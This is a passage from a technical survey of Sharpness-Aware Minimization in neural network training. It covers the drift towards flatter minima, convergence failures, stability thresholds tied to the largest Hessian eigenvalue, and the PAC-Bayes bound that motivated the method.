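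The two points that SAM cycles between also do not solve the min-max problem from which Foret and colleagues derived it. On a quadratic loss, the minimum solves that problem. In the one-weight example, the highest loss within 0.5 of the minimum is 0.5, while the highest loss within 0.5 of either cycle point is 0.78.

### How the jumps produce a drift

On a general loss, the curvature can differ from one minimum to the next. Bartlett and colleagues consider a single SAM step that starts from one of the two cycle points around a minimum. They show that the step is the sum of a jump to the other side, a small error and the drift

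−(ηρ²/2) · (2/(2 − ηλ_max))² · ∇λ_max

∇λ_max is the gradient of the largest eigenvalue with respect to the weights, and the drift points in the direction in which λ_max falls fastest. The squared factor lies between 1 and 1.78 for the learning rates that the quadratic theorem allows, so the size of the drift is roughly ηρ²/2 times that of ∇λ_max. The drift result assumes that the third derivatives of the loss change at a limited rate. Its error is of order ηρ²(η + ρ), which is reliably smaller than the drift only if both η and ρ are small.

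An eigenvalue of the Hessian is a second derivative of the loss, so its gradient is a third derivative. SAM obtains it from two ordinary gradients per step. The first gradient, at the current weights, points along the top eigenvector v and so supplies the direction of the uphill step. SAM then takes the second gradient at a distance of r + ρ from the minimum. At a distance ε along v, a Taylor expansion of the gradient gives

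∇L ≈ ελ_max v + ½ε²∇λ_max

ε is r + ρ on one side of the minimum and −(r + ρ) on the other. The first term changes sign at each step, so it cancels over a pair of steps. The second term depends on ε², so it has the same sign on both sides and accumulates. Adding the gradients at two points on opposite sides of a minimum, equally far from it, is a standard numerical estimate of a third derivative.

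For example, the loss L(x, y) = ½(1 + x²)y² has a minimum at every point with y = 0. The curvature across the valley there is 1 + x², so the valley is flattest at x = 0. At x = 1 the curvature is 2, and with η = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, y alternates between about 0.025 and −0.025. The ascent point is then at |y| = 0.125, where the slope along x is xy² ≈ 0.0156, so each step lowers x by 0.2 × 0.0156, or about 0.003. After about 250 steps, x has fallen to 0.5 and the curvature to 1.25.

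GD does not move if it starts at y = 0. If it starts at y = 0.025, y shrinks by 40% at every step and x falls by only about 0.0002 in total.

Bartlett and colleagues simulated a similar loss with a single minimum. Around this minimum, the loss becomes less sharp as one weight moves away from zero. Gradient descent went straight to the minimum, while SAM drifted away from it towards less sharp points with higher loss. Gradient descent with random noise added to each gradient wandered among sharper and flatter points with no consistent direction, so this kind of noise did not reproduce SAM's drift. The drift depends on SAM evaluating gradients at a distance from the current weights, on alternate sides of the valley.

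### Why normalisation sustains the movement

The drift continues only as long as the ascent point stays away from the valley floor. Dai and colleagues argue that normalisation keeps it away. Without normalisation, the uphill step shrinks with the gradient near a minimum, and the update becomes nearly the same as in gradient descent.

In the valley example, unnormalised SAM with the same η and ρ, starting at x = 1 and y = 0.025, multiplies y by about 0.52 at each step. It lowers x by about 0.00025 in total, little more than GD does, whereas normalised SAM moves x more than ten times that distance in one step.

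Dai and colleagues prove a similar result for losses of the form ℓ(xy), where ℓ is a convex, symmetric function with its minimum at zero. Every point on either axis is a minimum, and with ℓ suitably scaled the curvature at (0, y) is y². GD, unnormalised SAM and normalised SAM all first approach the y-axis. If the learning rate η is large enough, GD then moves along the axis until y² is about 2/η, and unnormalised SAM until (1 + ρy²)y² is about 2/η. With η = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, GD stops at a curvature of about 5 and unnormalised SAM at about 3.7. These are the two algorithms' stability limits on a quadratic loss, so each moves along the axis only while the minimum is too sharp for it to converge there. Normalised SAM continues until it is close to the origin, the flattest point, for a wide range of η and ρ.

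The result for unnormalised SAM extends to smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. For small enough η and ρ, unnormalised SAM travels a total distance of at most a constant times the square root of the initial excess loss, so if it starts near a minimum, it stays near it.

To test this in a real network, Dai and colleagues started a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from a deliberately bad minimum, with 100% training accuracy but only 48% test accuracy. They used mini-batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001. Without SAM, test accuracy stayed at 48%. With normalised SAM, it kept rising while training accuracy remained at 100%. Unnormalised SAM also got stuck when ρ was small, and it left the set of minima when ρ was larger. Normalised SAM can therefore move between solutions that fit the training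 data equally well, and this movement can improve predictions. The experiment does not establish that lower curvature caused the improvement, because test accuracy alone cannot separate the effect of curvature from the effects of other changes during training.

The theorems about unnormalised SAM getting stuck assume full-batch gradients, so they don't establish that SAM needs normalisation in ordinary mini-batch training. In the mini-batch experiments by Luo and colleagues, the normalised and unnormalised versions reached almost the same test accuracy at most group sizes. If SAM's advantage came from a drift that only normalisation can sustain, the unnormalised version should have lost most of that advantage. It may have kept it because mini-batch gradients need not vanish where the full gradient does, so the unnormalised uphill step can keep a useful length.

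### Failure to converge

Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, studied how a fixed radius ρ limits SAM's convergence. Earlier convergence proofs assumed either that ρ shrinks during training or that there is no normalisation, but practical SAM uses a constant ρ and normalisation. The table gives their results for this version of SAM on smooth losses. The results in the mini-batch column also require the gradient noise to be bounded.

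| Type of loss | Full-batch SAM | Mini-batch SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Converges to the minimum | Expected loss comes within order ρ² of the minimum |
| Convex | Gradient shrinks to zero | Gradient shrinks to order ρ |
| Non-convex | Gradient shrinks to order ρ | Gradient shrinks to order ρ, if the slope of the loss is also limited |

Si and Yun's result for strongly convex losses is compatible with the permanent cycle because they use a smaller learning rate η for longer runs. The size of the cycle is proportional to η when η is small, so the cycle shrinks as the planned number of steps T grows. The remaining loss falls as 1/T², apart from logarithmic factors, whereas GD converges exponentially fast on such losses. Si and Yun also prove that no choice of learning rate gives SAM a better guarantee than 1/T².

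For full-batch SAM on non-convex losses, Si and Yun use a sine wave to show that the leftover gradient is sometimes unavoidable. The wave repeats every 1.2ρ. If the weight is 0.2ρ from a minimum, an uphill step of length ρ takes it exactly to the next minimum, where the gradient is zero. SAM therefore stops, although the gradient at the weight itself is not zero. If the weight is slightly to either side of this point, the updates move it back. Si and Yun prove that from a random starting point, with η at most one over the maximum curvature, SAM converges to such a point with probability 1.

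Mini-batches can cause similar trouble even on a simple quadratic loss. In another example, two thirds of the mini-batches have a loss that peaks at w = 7ρ/6. The uphill step overshoots the peak, and the gradient on the far side then pushes the weight towards the peak instead of away from it. A weight that starts between ρ/6 and 13ρ/6 stays in that interval, so it never reaches the minimum of the average loss, which is at zero. Averaging the weights over many steps does not help. On losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the gap between the loss SAM reaches and the minimum can be arbitrarily large, however small ρ is.

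Si and Yun constructed these examples as worst cases, and a small leftover error need not matter in practice. In the valley example, it amounts to a loss of about 0.0006. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which shrinks the cycle roughly in proportion but also slows the drift.

Some recent methods restore exact convergence by changing the radius during training. *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a clipped radius, which keeps its usual length while the gradient is large and shrinks in proportion to the gradient near a stationary point. *Curvature-Scaled Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proves that, for a class of losses whose curvature can depend on the gradient, an uphill step along the gradient must behave this way to keep the resulting distortion under uniform control. But a step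 that shrinks with the gradient makes the update behave like unnormalised SAM near a minimum. If the analysis by Dai and colleagues carries over, these methods give up some or all of the long drift along the minima in exchange for convergence.

### False stationary points

Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers*, show that the sine wave is an instance of a more general failure. They define a hallucinated minimiser as a point w with three properties:

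- The gradient of the loss at w is not zero.
- The gradient at the ascent point is zero, so the SAM update stops.
- The loss at the ascent point, seen as a function of w, has a local minimum at w.

This cannot happen on a convex loss, because a step of length ρ along the gradient raises the loss by at least ρ‖∇L(w)‖ and so cannot end at a minimum.

On non-convex losses, Park and colleagues prove that hallucinated minimisers exist whenever a continuously differentiable loss has a global minimum w* and an isolated local maximum. They draw a contour of constant loss tightly around the local maximum and take the point on it farthest from w*. The contour there is perpendicular to the line towards w*, so the gradient, which points uphill into the enclosed region, points straight at w*. If ρ equals the distance to w*, the uphill step lands on the minimum. Different contours give different distances,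 so the failure occurs for a range of ρ. The values of ρ in this construction are at least as large as the distance between the maximum and the minimum, which suggests that the problem mainly arises when ρ is large.

They also give conditions under which full-batch SAM converges to hallucinated minimisers from nearby starting points. The loss must be real-analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point), the hallucinated minimisers must form a bounded set separate from other minima of the loss at the ascent point, and the learning rate must be small enough. There is also a stability condition, which holds if ρ times the largest absolute Hessian eigenvalue is smaller than the gradient's norm at every point in the set.

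Their clearest experiment trained a two-layer network with smooth activations on the MNIST handwritten digits. After 20 million full-batch updates with ρ = 1.8, the gradient norm was 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ at the ascent point but 0.063 at the weights. When they moved the weights a distance of 0.1 in a random direction, SAM returned to the same region after 1,000 more steps. They also trained the network from 80 random starts at each of several values of the radius ρ. With ρ = 1.0, every run reached nearly zero loss. At larger radii, many runs levelled off at a positive loss and had poor test accuracy, while others with the same radius trained normally.

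A ResNet-18 trained with full-batch gradients on CIFAR-10 showed similar signs. At the end of training with ρ = 1.5, the "uphill" step lowered the loss from 0.773 at the weights to 0.001 at the ascent point. The gradient norm fell from about 11.9 to 0.011, which is not as close to zero as in the MNIST run. With ρ = 0.5, the step also lowered the loss, from 0.081 to 0.001. The theorems do not cover this network because its activations are not smooth.

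To prevent these failures, Park and colleagues train without SAM for the first 10% of the run and then switch it on. They reason that early training passes through regions of high loss, where hallucinated minimisers are more likely to trap it. In the MNIST experiments, delaying SAM removed the failures at every radius they tried. The table shows average test accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with ordinary mini-batches.

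| Radius ρ | SAM throughout | SGD first, then SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.29 | 74.48 |
| 0.4 | 76.36 | 77.22 |
| 0.7 | 69.64 | 73.35 |
| 1.0 | 61.58 | 67.93 |

The switch helps most when ρ is large, but even with it, accuracy falls by more than nine points between ρ = 0.4 and ρ = 1.0, so early trapping is unlikely to be the only reason large radii work badly. In a finer search over radii, both schedules did best at ρ = 0.3, where using SAM throughout gave 77.05% accuracy and switching gave 77.49%. Early trapping seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the radius is well chosen.

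### From full-batch steps to mini-batch training

The drift theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers only a single step from exactly the right position beside a minimum. It does not prove that SAM reaches such a position in a network or stays close to the cycle as it drifts. Wen and colleagues follow the weights over many steps, but only for very small η and ρ. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how momentum, which most practical training uses, changes the motion, and what SAM does on losses that have their minimum at infinity, such as the logistic loss.

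*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* confirms that the drift follows the gradient of λ_max only if the uphill step lines up with the top eigenvector. With mini-batches, successive steps may also cross different valleys. The weights may still drift towards flatter regions, but the full-batch theorem does not establish which measure of sharpness would fall.

Oscillation during training is not good evidence for the mechanism either. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that the loss in mini-batch SGD can keep oscillating for reasons unrelated to instability. GD also bounces across valleys at the edge of stability, where λ_max is near 2/η. A convincing test in a network would have to measure whether SAM's uphill steps line up with one steep direction, on alternate sides of the valley, and whether the curvature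 in that direction falls at about the predicted rate.

Even a successful test would not show whether the drift improves predictions. Bartlett and colleagues list this first among the questions their work raises. They cite experiments in which networks at wide minima did well on new data. But because the width of a minimum depends on how the network is parametrised, they conclude that any explanation of generalisation must account for how the algorithm interacts with a particular parametrisation.

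## Effects on the largest Hessian eigenvalues during training

The drift towards lower λ_max is slow, and the theorems about it apply only close to a minimum. But measurements during training show that SAM can lower λ_max early in a run, while the loss is still high. The usual explanation is that the learning rate limits the curvature at which an optimiser remains stable, and this limit is lower for SAM than for GD.

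### The stability limit of gradient descent

GD's limit of 2/η on λ_max also follows from how one step changes a quadratic loss. The change is −η‖∇L‖² + ½η²∇LᵀH∇L. The first term is the gain from moving downhill and the second is the cost of curvature. If the gradient lies along the top eigenvector, the total is

−η‖∇L‖²(1 − ηλ_max/2)

The loss falls if λ_max is below 2/η. If λ_max is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so the loss rises and the weights diverge.

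A network's curvature can change, however, and in 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that in full-batch training λ_max often rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime they called the edge of stability. The valley L = ½a(s)x² shows how λ_max can stay near 2/η. When the curvature a(s) exceeds 2/η, x oscillates with growing amplitude. The slope along the valley grows with x², so larger oscillations push s harder towards lower curvature. Once a(s) falls below 2/η, the oscillations shrink.

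### SAM's threshold

Long and Bartlett (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, repeated the GD calculation for normalised full-batch SAM. Let g be the norm of the gradient at the current weights, and suppose the gradient lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Moving uphill by ρ adds ρλ to the gradient's norm, so SAM's gradient is 1 + ρλ/g times the ordinary one. SAM therefore takes the step that GD would take with a learning rate of η(1 + ρλ/g). Putting this into GD's condition gives the threshold

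ηλ(1 + ρλ/g) = 2

This is a quadratic equation in λ, and its positive solution is

λ = (g/2ρ)(√(1 + 8ρ/(ηg)) − 1)

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and gradient norm g = 0.1, SAM's threshold is about 5.4, whereas GD's is 20. SAM's threshold rises to 12.4 at g = 1 and drops to 1.9 at g = 0.01. For small g it is roughly √(2g/(ηρ)), so it falls towards zero as training converges.

Crossing the threshold does less harm than crossing 2/η does for GD. The loss rises for a step, but the gradient then grows, which raises the threshold. Normalised SAM therefore stays bounded on a quadratic loss, as Dai and colleagues proved for η < 2/λ_max.

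The two-point cycle that Bartlett and colleagues found lies exactly on the threshold. In the example with λ = 4, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the weight alternates between 0.125 and −0.125. The gradient norm at both points is 0.5, which satisfies the threshold equation, 0.4 × (1 + 2/0.5) = 2. The curvature is fixed in this example, so the gradient must have adjusted to meet the threshold. A network oscillating across one steep valley would also match the threshold at any λ_max below 2/η. A match is good evidence of oscillation, but showing that the threshold has pushed the curvature down also requires comparing λ_max with its value under GD.

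### How closely networks follow the threshold

Long and Bartlett made both comparisons in three settings, with one run for each combination of η and ρ:

- a fully connected network trained on MNIST with full-batch gradients
- a convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradients
- a small Transformer, trained on Shakespeare's text with mini-batches of 128 to predict the next character

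On MNIST with ρ = 0.1, λ_max with SAM was about a tenth of its value with GD. It tracked SAM's threshold closely, and both fell as the gradients shrank. On CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues were orders of magnitude below 2/η, and SAM reached its threshold even at learning rates too small for GD to reach its own. On the Transformer, λ_max also agreed substantially with SAM's threshold, although Long and Bartlett had to estimate the Hessian from mini-batches, which adds noise. They chose the settings after preliminary runs, partly to avoid learning rates too low to reach the threshold, so the agreement may not extend to all settings.

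In the MNIST network, the three largest eigenvalues were nearly equal, as one would expect if SAM pushes the largest eigenvalue down until it meets the next. This near-equality also means that the network was close to violating the drift theorems' assumption that λ_max is clearly separated from the second eigenvalue.

The gradient at the weights was noticeably aligned with the top eigenvector, and the gradient at the ascent point was usually more so, though this pattern reversed in the Transformer at the smallest learning rates. On a quadratic loss with no negative curvature, the gradient at the ascent point must be more aligned, because the uphill step multiplies the gradient's component along each eigenvector by 1 + ρλ/g, which is largest for the top eigenvector. Long and Bartlett consider the cause in real networks unclear.

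### Curvature reduction far from a minimum

*SAM operates far from home* (Agarwala and Dauphin, 2023) reached a similar conclusion for unnormalised SAM, for which the threshold is ηλ(1 + ρλ) = 2. This is the normalised formula with g = 1, so at η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05 the threshold is λ = 12.4 regardless of the gradient.

They studied it first in a model whose outputs are quadratic functions of the weights. With squared error, a linear model has the same Hessian everywhere, so the quadratic model is about the simplest in which curvature can change during training. They tracked the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, where J contains the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. Once the model fits the data exactly, these are the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian.

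For random quadratic terms, they calculated that the first full-batch SAM step shrinks each singular value of J, on average, by an amount proportional to ηρ times the squared prediction error in the corresponding direction. GD removes the error fastest in the directions of highest curvature, so SAM's effect there soon becomes small. At a learning rate of 0.003, SAM accordingly failed to reduce the largest eigenvalues, and in some runs they ended up larger than without it. At 0.08, λ_max settled at SAM's threshold, which is about 15 for the radius they used (0.04), compared with 25 for GD.

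Large learning rates are therefore essential to this effect. Wen and colleagues' theorem about full-batch SAM covers the opposite limit, where η is very small and training lasts much longer. The two results describe different ways of lowering λ_max, and a training run may involve either or both.

For mini-batches, the same calculation has an extra term that depends on each example's error. That term can remain large after the error in the top direction has disappeared, so Agarwala and Dauphin expect SAM to reduce curvature more strongly early in training when batches are small.

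They then trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches, squared error and a learning rate η that fell gradually to zero. λ_max rose during training with every method, as expected when 2/η is rising, but it rose less with larger ρ. With the larger values of ρ, ηλ_max(1 + ρλ_max) stayed close to 2, often slightly above it. Larger ρ already gave a lower λ_max early in training.

Mini-batch gradient norms barely changed during SAM training. This supports the suggestion that unnormalised SAM works well in practice because mini-batch gradients do not vanish. When the gradient norm is steady, normalised and unnormalised SAM differ by little more than a rescaling of ρ.

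### Stability near a minimum with mini-batches

Long and Bartlett's calculation assumes that every step uses the same loss. With mini-batches, stability also depends on how much the curvature differs between examples. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, examine linear stability, which means that the expected squared distance from a minimum stays bounded when the model is linearised there.

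They measure the agreement between examples by their coherence, σ. If H_i is the Hessian of example i's loss, they form a matrix S with entries √Tr(H_iH_j) and define

σ = λ_max(S) / max_i λ_max(H_i)

Suppose there are 100 examples, each with a single direction of curvature c. If they all share the same direction, σ is 100. If the directions are all perpendicular, S is diagonal and σ is 1.

When SGD draws one example at a time, each draw multiplies the displacement along that example's direction by 1 − ηc, so SGD is stable in both cases only if c < 2/η. The Hessian of the average loss has λ_max = c when the directions agree and λ_max = c/100 when they are perpendicular. SGD can therefore remain at a minimum with λ_max up to 2/η in the first case, but only up to 0.02/η in the second.

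Chang and Khanna replace the gradient norm in the SAM update with a constant α. SAM then behaves like SGD on a loss with effective curvature λ(1 + ρλ/α). They prove convergence if this curvature is positive and below 2/η in every direction and the mini-batch noise decays fast enough. The upper limit is Long and Bartlett's threshold with α in place of g. However, fixing α removes the normalisation, so near a minimum the result describes unnormalised SAM with a multiplier of ρ/α.

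Their condition for divergence is less informative about large networks. Under this condition, the curvature at which SAM must diverge is lower than that for SGD by a factor of 1 + ρλ_min/α, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A network with more weights than it needs to fit the data has directions with no curvature at its minima, so λ_min is zero and the factor is 1. Taken literally, the condition is no stricter for SAM than for SGD in such a network.

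Chang and Khanna conclude that SAM favours flatter minima and, among these, minima with high coherence. In their own two-layer network, curvature fell as predicted, but so did coherence:

| Method | λ_max | Trace | Coherence σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 6.78 | 52.0 | 133.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.01 | 6.21 | 48.4 | 121.5 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 4.99 | 38.5 | 90.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.83 | 29.1 | 65.7 |

They point out that a flatter minimum needs less coherence to be stable. The drop is therefore consistent with the stability condition, but it is not evidence that SAM selects coherent solutions.

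### A bound involving batch size

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive an explicit limit for mini-batch SAM. At any linearly stable minimum,

λ_max ≤ ∛(bΓ/(2ρη²))

where b is the batch size and Γ is an upper bound on the expected gradient norm during training. The cube root arises because curvature enters the effect of mini-batch noise three times. The noise is larger in steep directions, SAM's uphill step amplifies it there, and a given displacement raises the loss more there. Together these raise the expected loss at each step by at least 2ρη²λ_max³/(bg) times its current value, where g is again the gradient norm. The bound follows from requiring this factor to be at most 1.

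The table compares the bound with the other limits for ρ = 0.05, taking both g and Γ to be 0.1.

| Learning rate η | GD's limit, 2/η | SAM's threshold (Long and Bartlett) | Cube-root bound, b = 128 | Cube-root bound, b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 5.4 | 23.4 | 14.7 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 19.0 | 109 | 68 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 62 | 504 | 317 |

At a learning rate of 0.1 and the common batch size of 128, the bound is weaker than 2/η, so it adds nothing. It becomes stricter than 2/η at lower learning rates or smaller batch sizes, but in all these cases it is well above Long and Bartlett's threshold. In practice Γ could be much larger than 0.1, since it has to cover every training step. With Γ = 1, the first entry for b = 128 rises from 23.4 to 50.4.

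The proof assumes squared error, a linearised model that fits every example exactly, and a full-batch gradient that is negligible compared with the single-example gradients. It also approximates the covariance of the gradient noise by treating each example's loss as nearly independent of the gradient of the model's output on that example.

Another difficulty is that the definition of stability requires the expected loss to stay below a fixed multiple of its starting value for every starting point close enough to the minimum. Normalised SAM cannot satisfy this on a full-batch quadratic loss. A run that starts much closer to the minimum than the two-point cycle moves outwards to the cycle, and the closer it starts, the larger the factor by which its loss grows. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to how curvature varies with b, η and ρ than as a guaranteed upper bound.

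Deng and Pang tested the predicted effect of ρ by training 900 models on CIFAR-100, using two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. For each combination of architecture, batch size and learning rate, they computed the rank correlation between ρ and λ_max, which is −1 if λ_max falls at every increase in ρ. All 50 correlations were negative, and 49 were statistically significant. They ranged from −0.68 to −0.99 for ResNet-18 and from −0.30 to −0.99 for VGG-19, a convolutional network without shortcut connections.

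This is strong evidence that a larger radius lowers λ_max in mini-batch training. It does not test the cube root, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, and every account of SAM in this section predicts the same order. Deng and Pang also report a correlation of about 0.9 between ∛(b/(2ρη²)) and test accuracy across all settings. They present this as support for the theory, but the positive sign is hard to reconcile with it, because the settings that should allow sharper minima had higher accuracy.

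### Measured eigenvalues for SGD and SAM

Deng and Pang (2026) and *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Huang, Deng and Pang, 2026) both report the largest Hessian eigenvalues of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The table lists their results alongside those of the two earlier comparisons.

| Study | Network and data | λ_max, SGD | λ_max, SAM | Reduction |
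|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foret and colleagues | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | about 24 | about 1 | 96% |
| Chang and Khanna | Two-layer network, synthetic data | 6.78 | 3.83 | 43% |
| Deng and Pang | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 290.5 | 166.6 | 43% |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 365.8 | 200.7 | 45% |

The two 2026 results are not fully independent, since the papers share two authors and report identical test accuracies for SGD and SAM. Huang and colleagues computed the Hessian on the test images, so their figures describe the curvature of the test loss. Even so, λ_max is clearly lower with SAM in all four comparisons. The more recent comparisons suggest that SAM roughly halves it, a much smaller effect than Foret and colleagues measured.

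The absolute values depend heavily on the learning-rate schedule. Huang and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.05, which gives GD a limit of 40, and both of their final eigenvalues are far above 40. This is possible because the learning rate fell towards zero during training, which raised the limit. The final λ_max alone therefore cannot show whether a network stayed near SAM's threshold.

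### Alignment with the top eigenvector

SAM acts most directly on λ_max when its uphill step points along the top eigenvector. To measure how nearly this happens, *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* uses the quantity

1 − min(‖u − v‖, ‖u + v‖)

where u is the unit vector along the uphill step and v is the unit top eigenvector. Taking the smaller distance is necessary because v and −v are equally valid eigenvectors. The measure is 1 for perfect alignment and about −0.41 for perpendicular vectors. For the drift to follow the gradient of λ_max, the theory requires alignment within order ρ of 1.

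In a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the plotted alignment was roughly between 0.3 and 0.8, and SAM did not reduce λ_max efficiently. The study calls this alignment poor, and it is weaker than the theory requires. But if the plot uses the definition above, these values correspond to angles of about 41° and 12° from the eigenvector, whereas a random direction in such a high-dimensional space would be almost exactly perpendicular to it. The finding is therefore compatible with the significant alignment that Long and Bartlett observed.

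The study also tested Reverse-SAM, which takes SAM's first step downhill instead of uphill. The term in SAM's update that reduces curvature depends on the square of that step, so reversing the step leaves the term unchanged. If this term explained SAM's advantage, Reverse-SAM should do about as well as SAM. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for SAM and 94.8% for SGD.

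However, reversing the step also changes the sign of the gradient penalty, so the algorithm favours steep slopes. In the stability limit, the factor 1 + ρλ/g becomes 1 − ρλ/g, so the optimiser stays stable at higher curvature than GD does. The result is therefore evidence against explanations that rely only on the slow drift near minima, but not against the stability account.

Eigen-SAM modifies SAM to align the uphill step more closely with the top Hessian eigenvector. It estimates this eigenvector every 100 training steps and adds its component perpendicular to the gradient to the uphill step. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports a smaller λ_max and Hessian trace with Eigen-SAM than with SAM, and accuracy of 78.3% compared with SAM's 77.4%.

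Duan, Chen and Guan (2026), in *X-SAM*, could not reproduce that gain in accuracy on the same network and data, where Eigen-SAM reached 73.7% and SAM 74.0%. They also measured a different angle, between the top eigenvector and the gradient SAM uses for its update, which is computed at the ascent point. In a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this angle was between 80° and 100° for about 45% of training. They argue that such nearly perpendicular updates can do little to lower λ_max.

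This seems to conflict with the alignment Long and Bartlett found at the ascent point, but the measurements differ. Duan and colleagues rescaled each layer's gradient to unit length before joining the layers, which gives small and large layers equal weight and can change the angle considerably. A perpendicular update can also lead to lower curvature. In the valley examples, the part of the update along the top eigenvector only moves the weights from side to side, while the part along the valley floor moves them towards lower curvature.

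X-SAM is meant to weaken the part of the update along the top eigenvector. In the X-SAM paper's experiments, λ_max fell faster than with SAM and stayed lower. The cause is uncertain because X-SAM also rescales the whole gradient to unit length before the update, so the steps do not shrink as the gradient does. This alone could make sharp regions unstable. Also, the published correction weakens the component only if its inner product with the estimated eigenvector is positive, and strengthens it otherwise. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the correction could either weaken or strengthen the component.

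### A few epochs of SAM at the end of training

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained networks with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. They kept the total number of epochs, the starting weights and the order of the mini-batches the same across runs. For a WideResNet-16-8 on CIFAR-10, switching for only the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error as using SAM throughout. Using any SAM at the end also sharply reduced λ_max. The pattern held across several architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they instead used SAM early and SGD late, SAM had little effect on test error or λ_max.

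The drift along the minima is probably too slow to explain this. Five epochs of CIFAR-10 take about 1,950 steps with a batch size of 128. At ρ = 0.05, the drift takes on the order of 4,000 steps even with a learning rate of 0.1, and 100 times as many if the rate has fallen to 0.001.

Zhou and colleagues propose a faster mechanism with two phases. In the first, the weights move away exponentially fast from the minimum that SGD found, because it is too sharp to be stable under SAM. They stay in the same valley, and in the second phase they converge quickly to a flatter minimum there. Their example has two weights, u and v, and the loss ½tanh²(v tanh(u)). Every point with v = 0 is a minimum, with curvature tanh²(u). After the switch to SAM, the weights move away from the line v = 0 and return to it at a smaller |u|.

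Their theorems use unnormalised SAM and assume that the uphill and downhill gradients come from independent mini-batches. The independence assumption is a serious limitation because Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM brings little improvement when the two gradients use different mini-batches. The experiments used ordinary SAM, so they do not have this limitation.

The importance of the last few epochs is compatible with the evidence that SAM lowers curvature early in training, because λ_max responds quickly to a change of optimiser. Agarwala and Dauphin tested switching their WideResNet from SGD to SAM, and from SAM to SGD, after 50 epochs. λ_max fell when they turned SAM on and rose when they turned it off, and it soon settled near the limit of whichever optimiser was running. SAM can therefore reduce λ_max throughout training even though only the last part determines its final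 value.

The late-switching results are harder to reconcile with the idea that early SAM steers the network into a better region of weight space, where it stays. If that were the main source of the improvement, SGD followed by a few epochs of SAM should do clearly worse than SAM throughout. Agarwala and Dauphin did find that using SAM only for the first 50 epochs gave lower test error than SGD, although using it late or throughout worked better. That small lasting benefit is unlikely to come from a lower λ_max, because λ_max had risen back to SGD's limit by then.

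## Whether flatness implies generalisation: bounds and counterexamples

SAM usually reaches minima with a lower λ_max than SGD does, but this improves predictions only if flatter minima generalise better. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) traces the intuition that they do to work from 1997, and describes the loss on new data as a randomly perturbed version of the training loss. Suppose the perturbation moves the minimum a distance s along a direction with curvature λ. The trained weights then have a loss on new data about ½λs² above the lowest possible, so the same shift raises the loss more at a sharper minimum.

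Theorists have derived bounds on test loss from flatness, but the bound behind SAM is too loose to guarantee anything about a large network. Others have constructed flat minima that generalise badly and sharp minima that generalise well. Flatness therefore does not imply generalisation, although it may still help in the networks people train in practice.

### The PAC-Bayes bound behind SAM

Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average loss of weights drawn from a probability distribution. Let L_test(w) be the expected loss of weights w on new data, n the number of training examples and D the number of weights, and suppose losses lie between 0 and 1.

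Choose a distribution P over the weights before looking at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every other distribution Q satisfies

E_Q[L_test] ≤ E_Q[L] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

Here E_Q is the average over weights from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. Q may depend on the data, so Foret and colleagues take it to be the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. For P they use a Gaussian centred on zero. With the best choice of width for P, the divergence is

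KL = (D/2) ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(Dσ²))

The best width depends on the trained weights, but P has to be fixed in advance. The proof therefore covers a list of possible widths at once, which adds some small terms to the bound.

The bound so far applies to a network with random noise added to its weights. To extend it to the trained network without noise, Foret and colleagues assume that adding the noise does not lower the test loss on average. They expect this to hold at the end of training, but not at arbitrary weights.

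The final step brings in the worst case. Gaussian noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length, close to σ√D. If ρ is slightly larger than that, the noise stays within ρ with probability at least 1 − 1/√n. The average training loss under noise can then exceed the worst loss within ρ by at most 1/√n. The result is

L_test(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + √( (D ln(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln n/D))²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + smaller terms) / (n − 1) )

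The maximum is SAM's objective. Foret and colleagues replaced the square-root term with an ordinary penalty on large weights because the term's exact form depends heavily on details of the proof.

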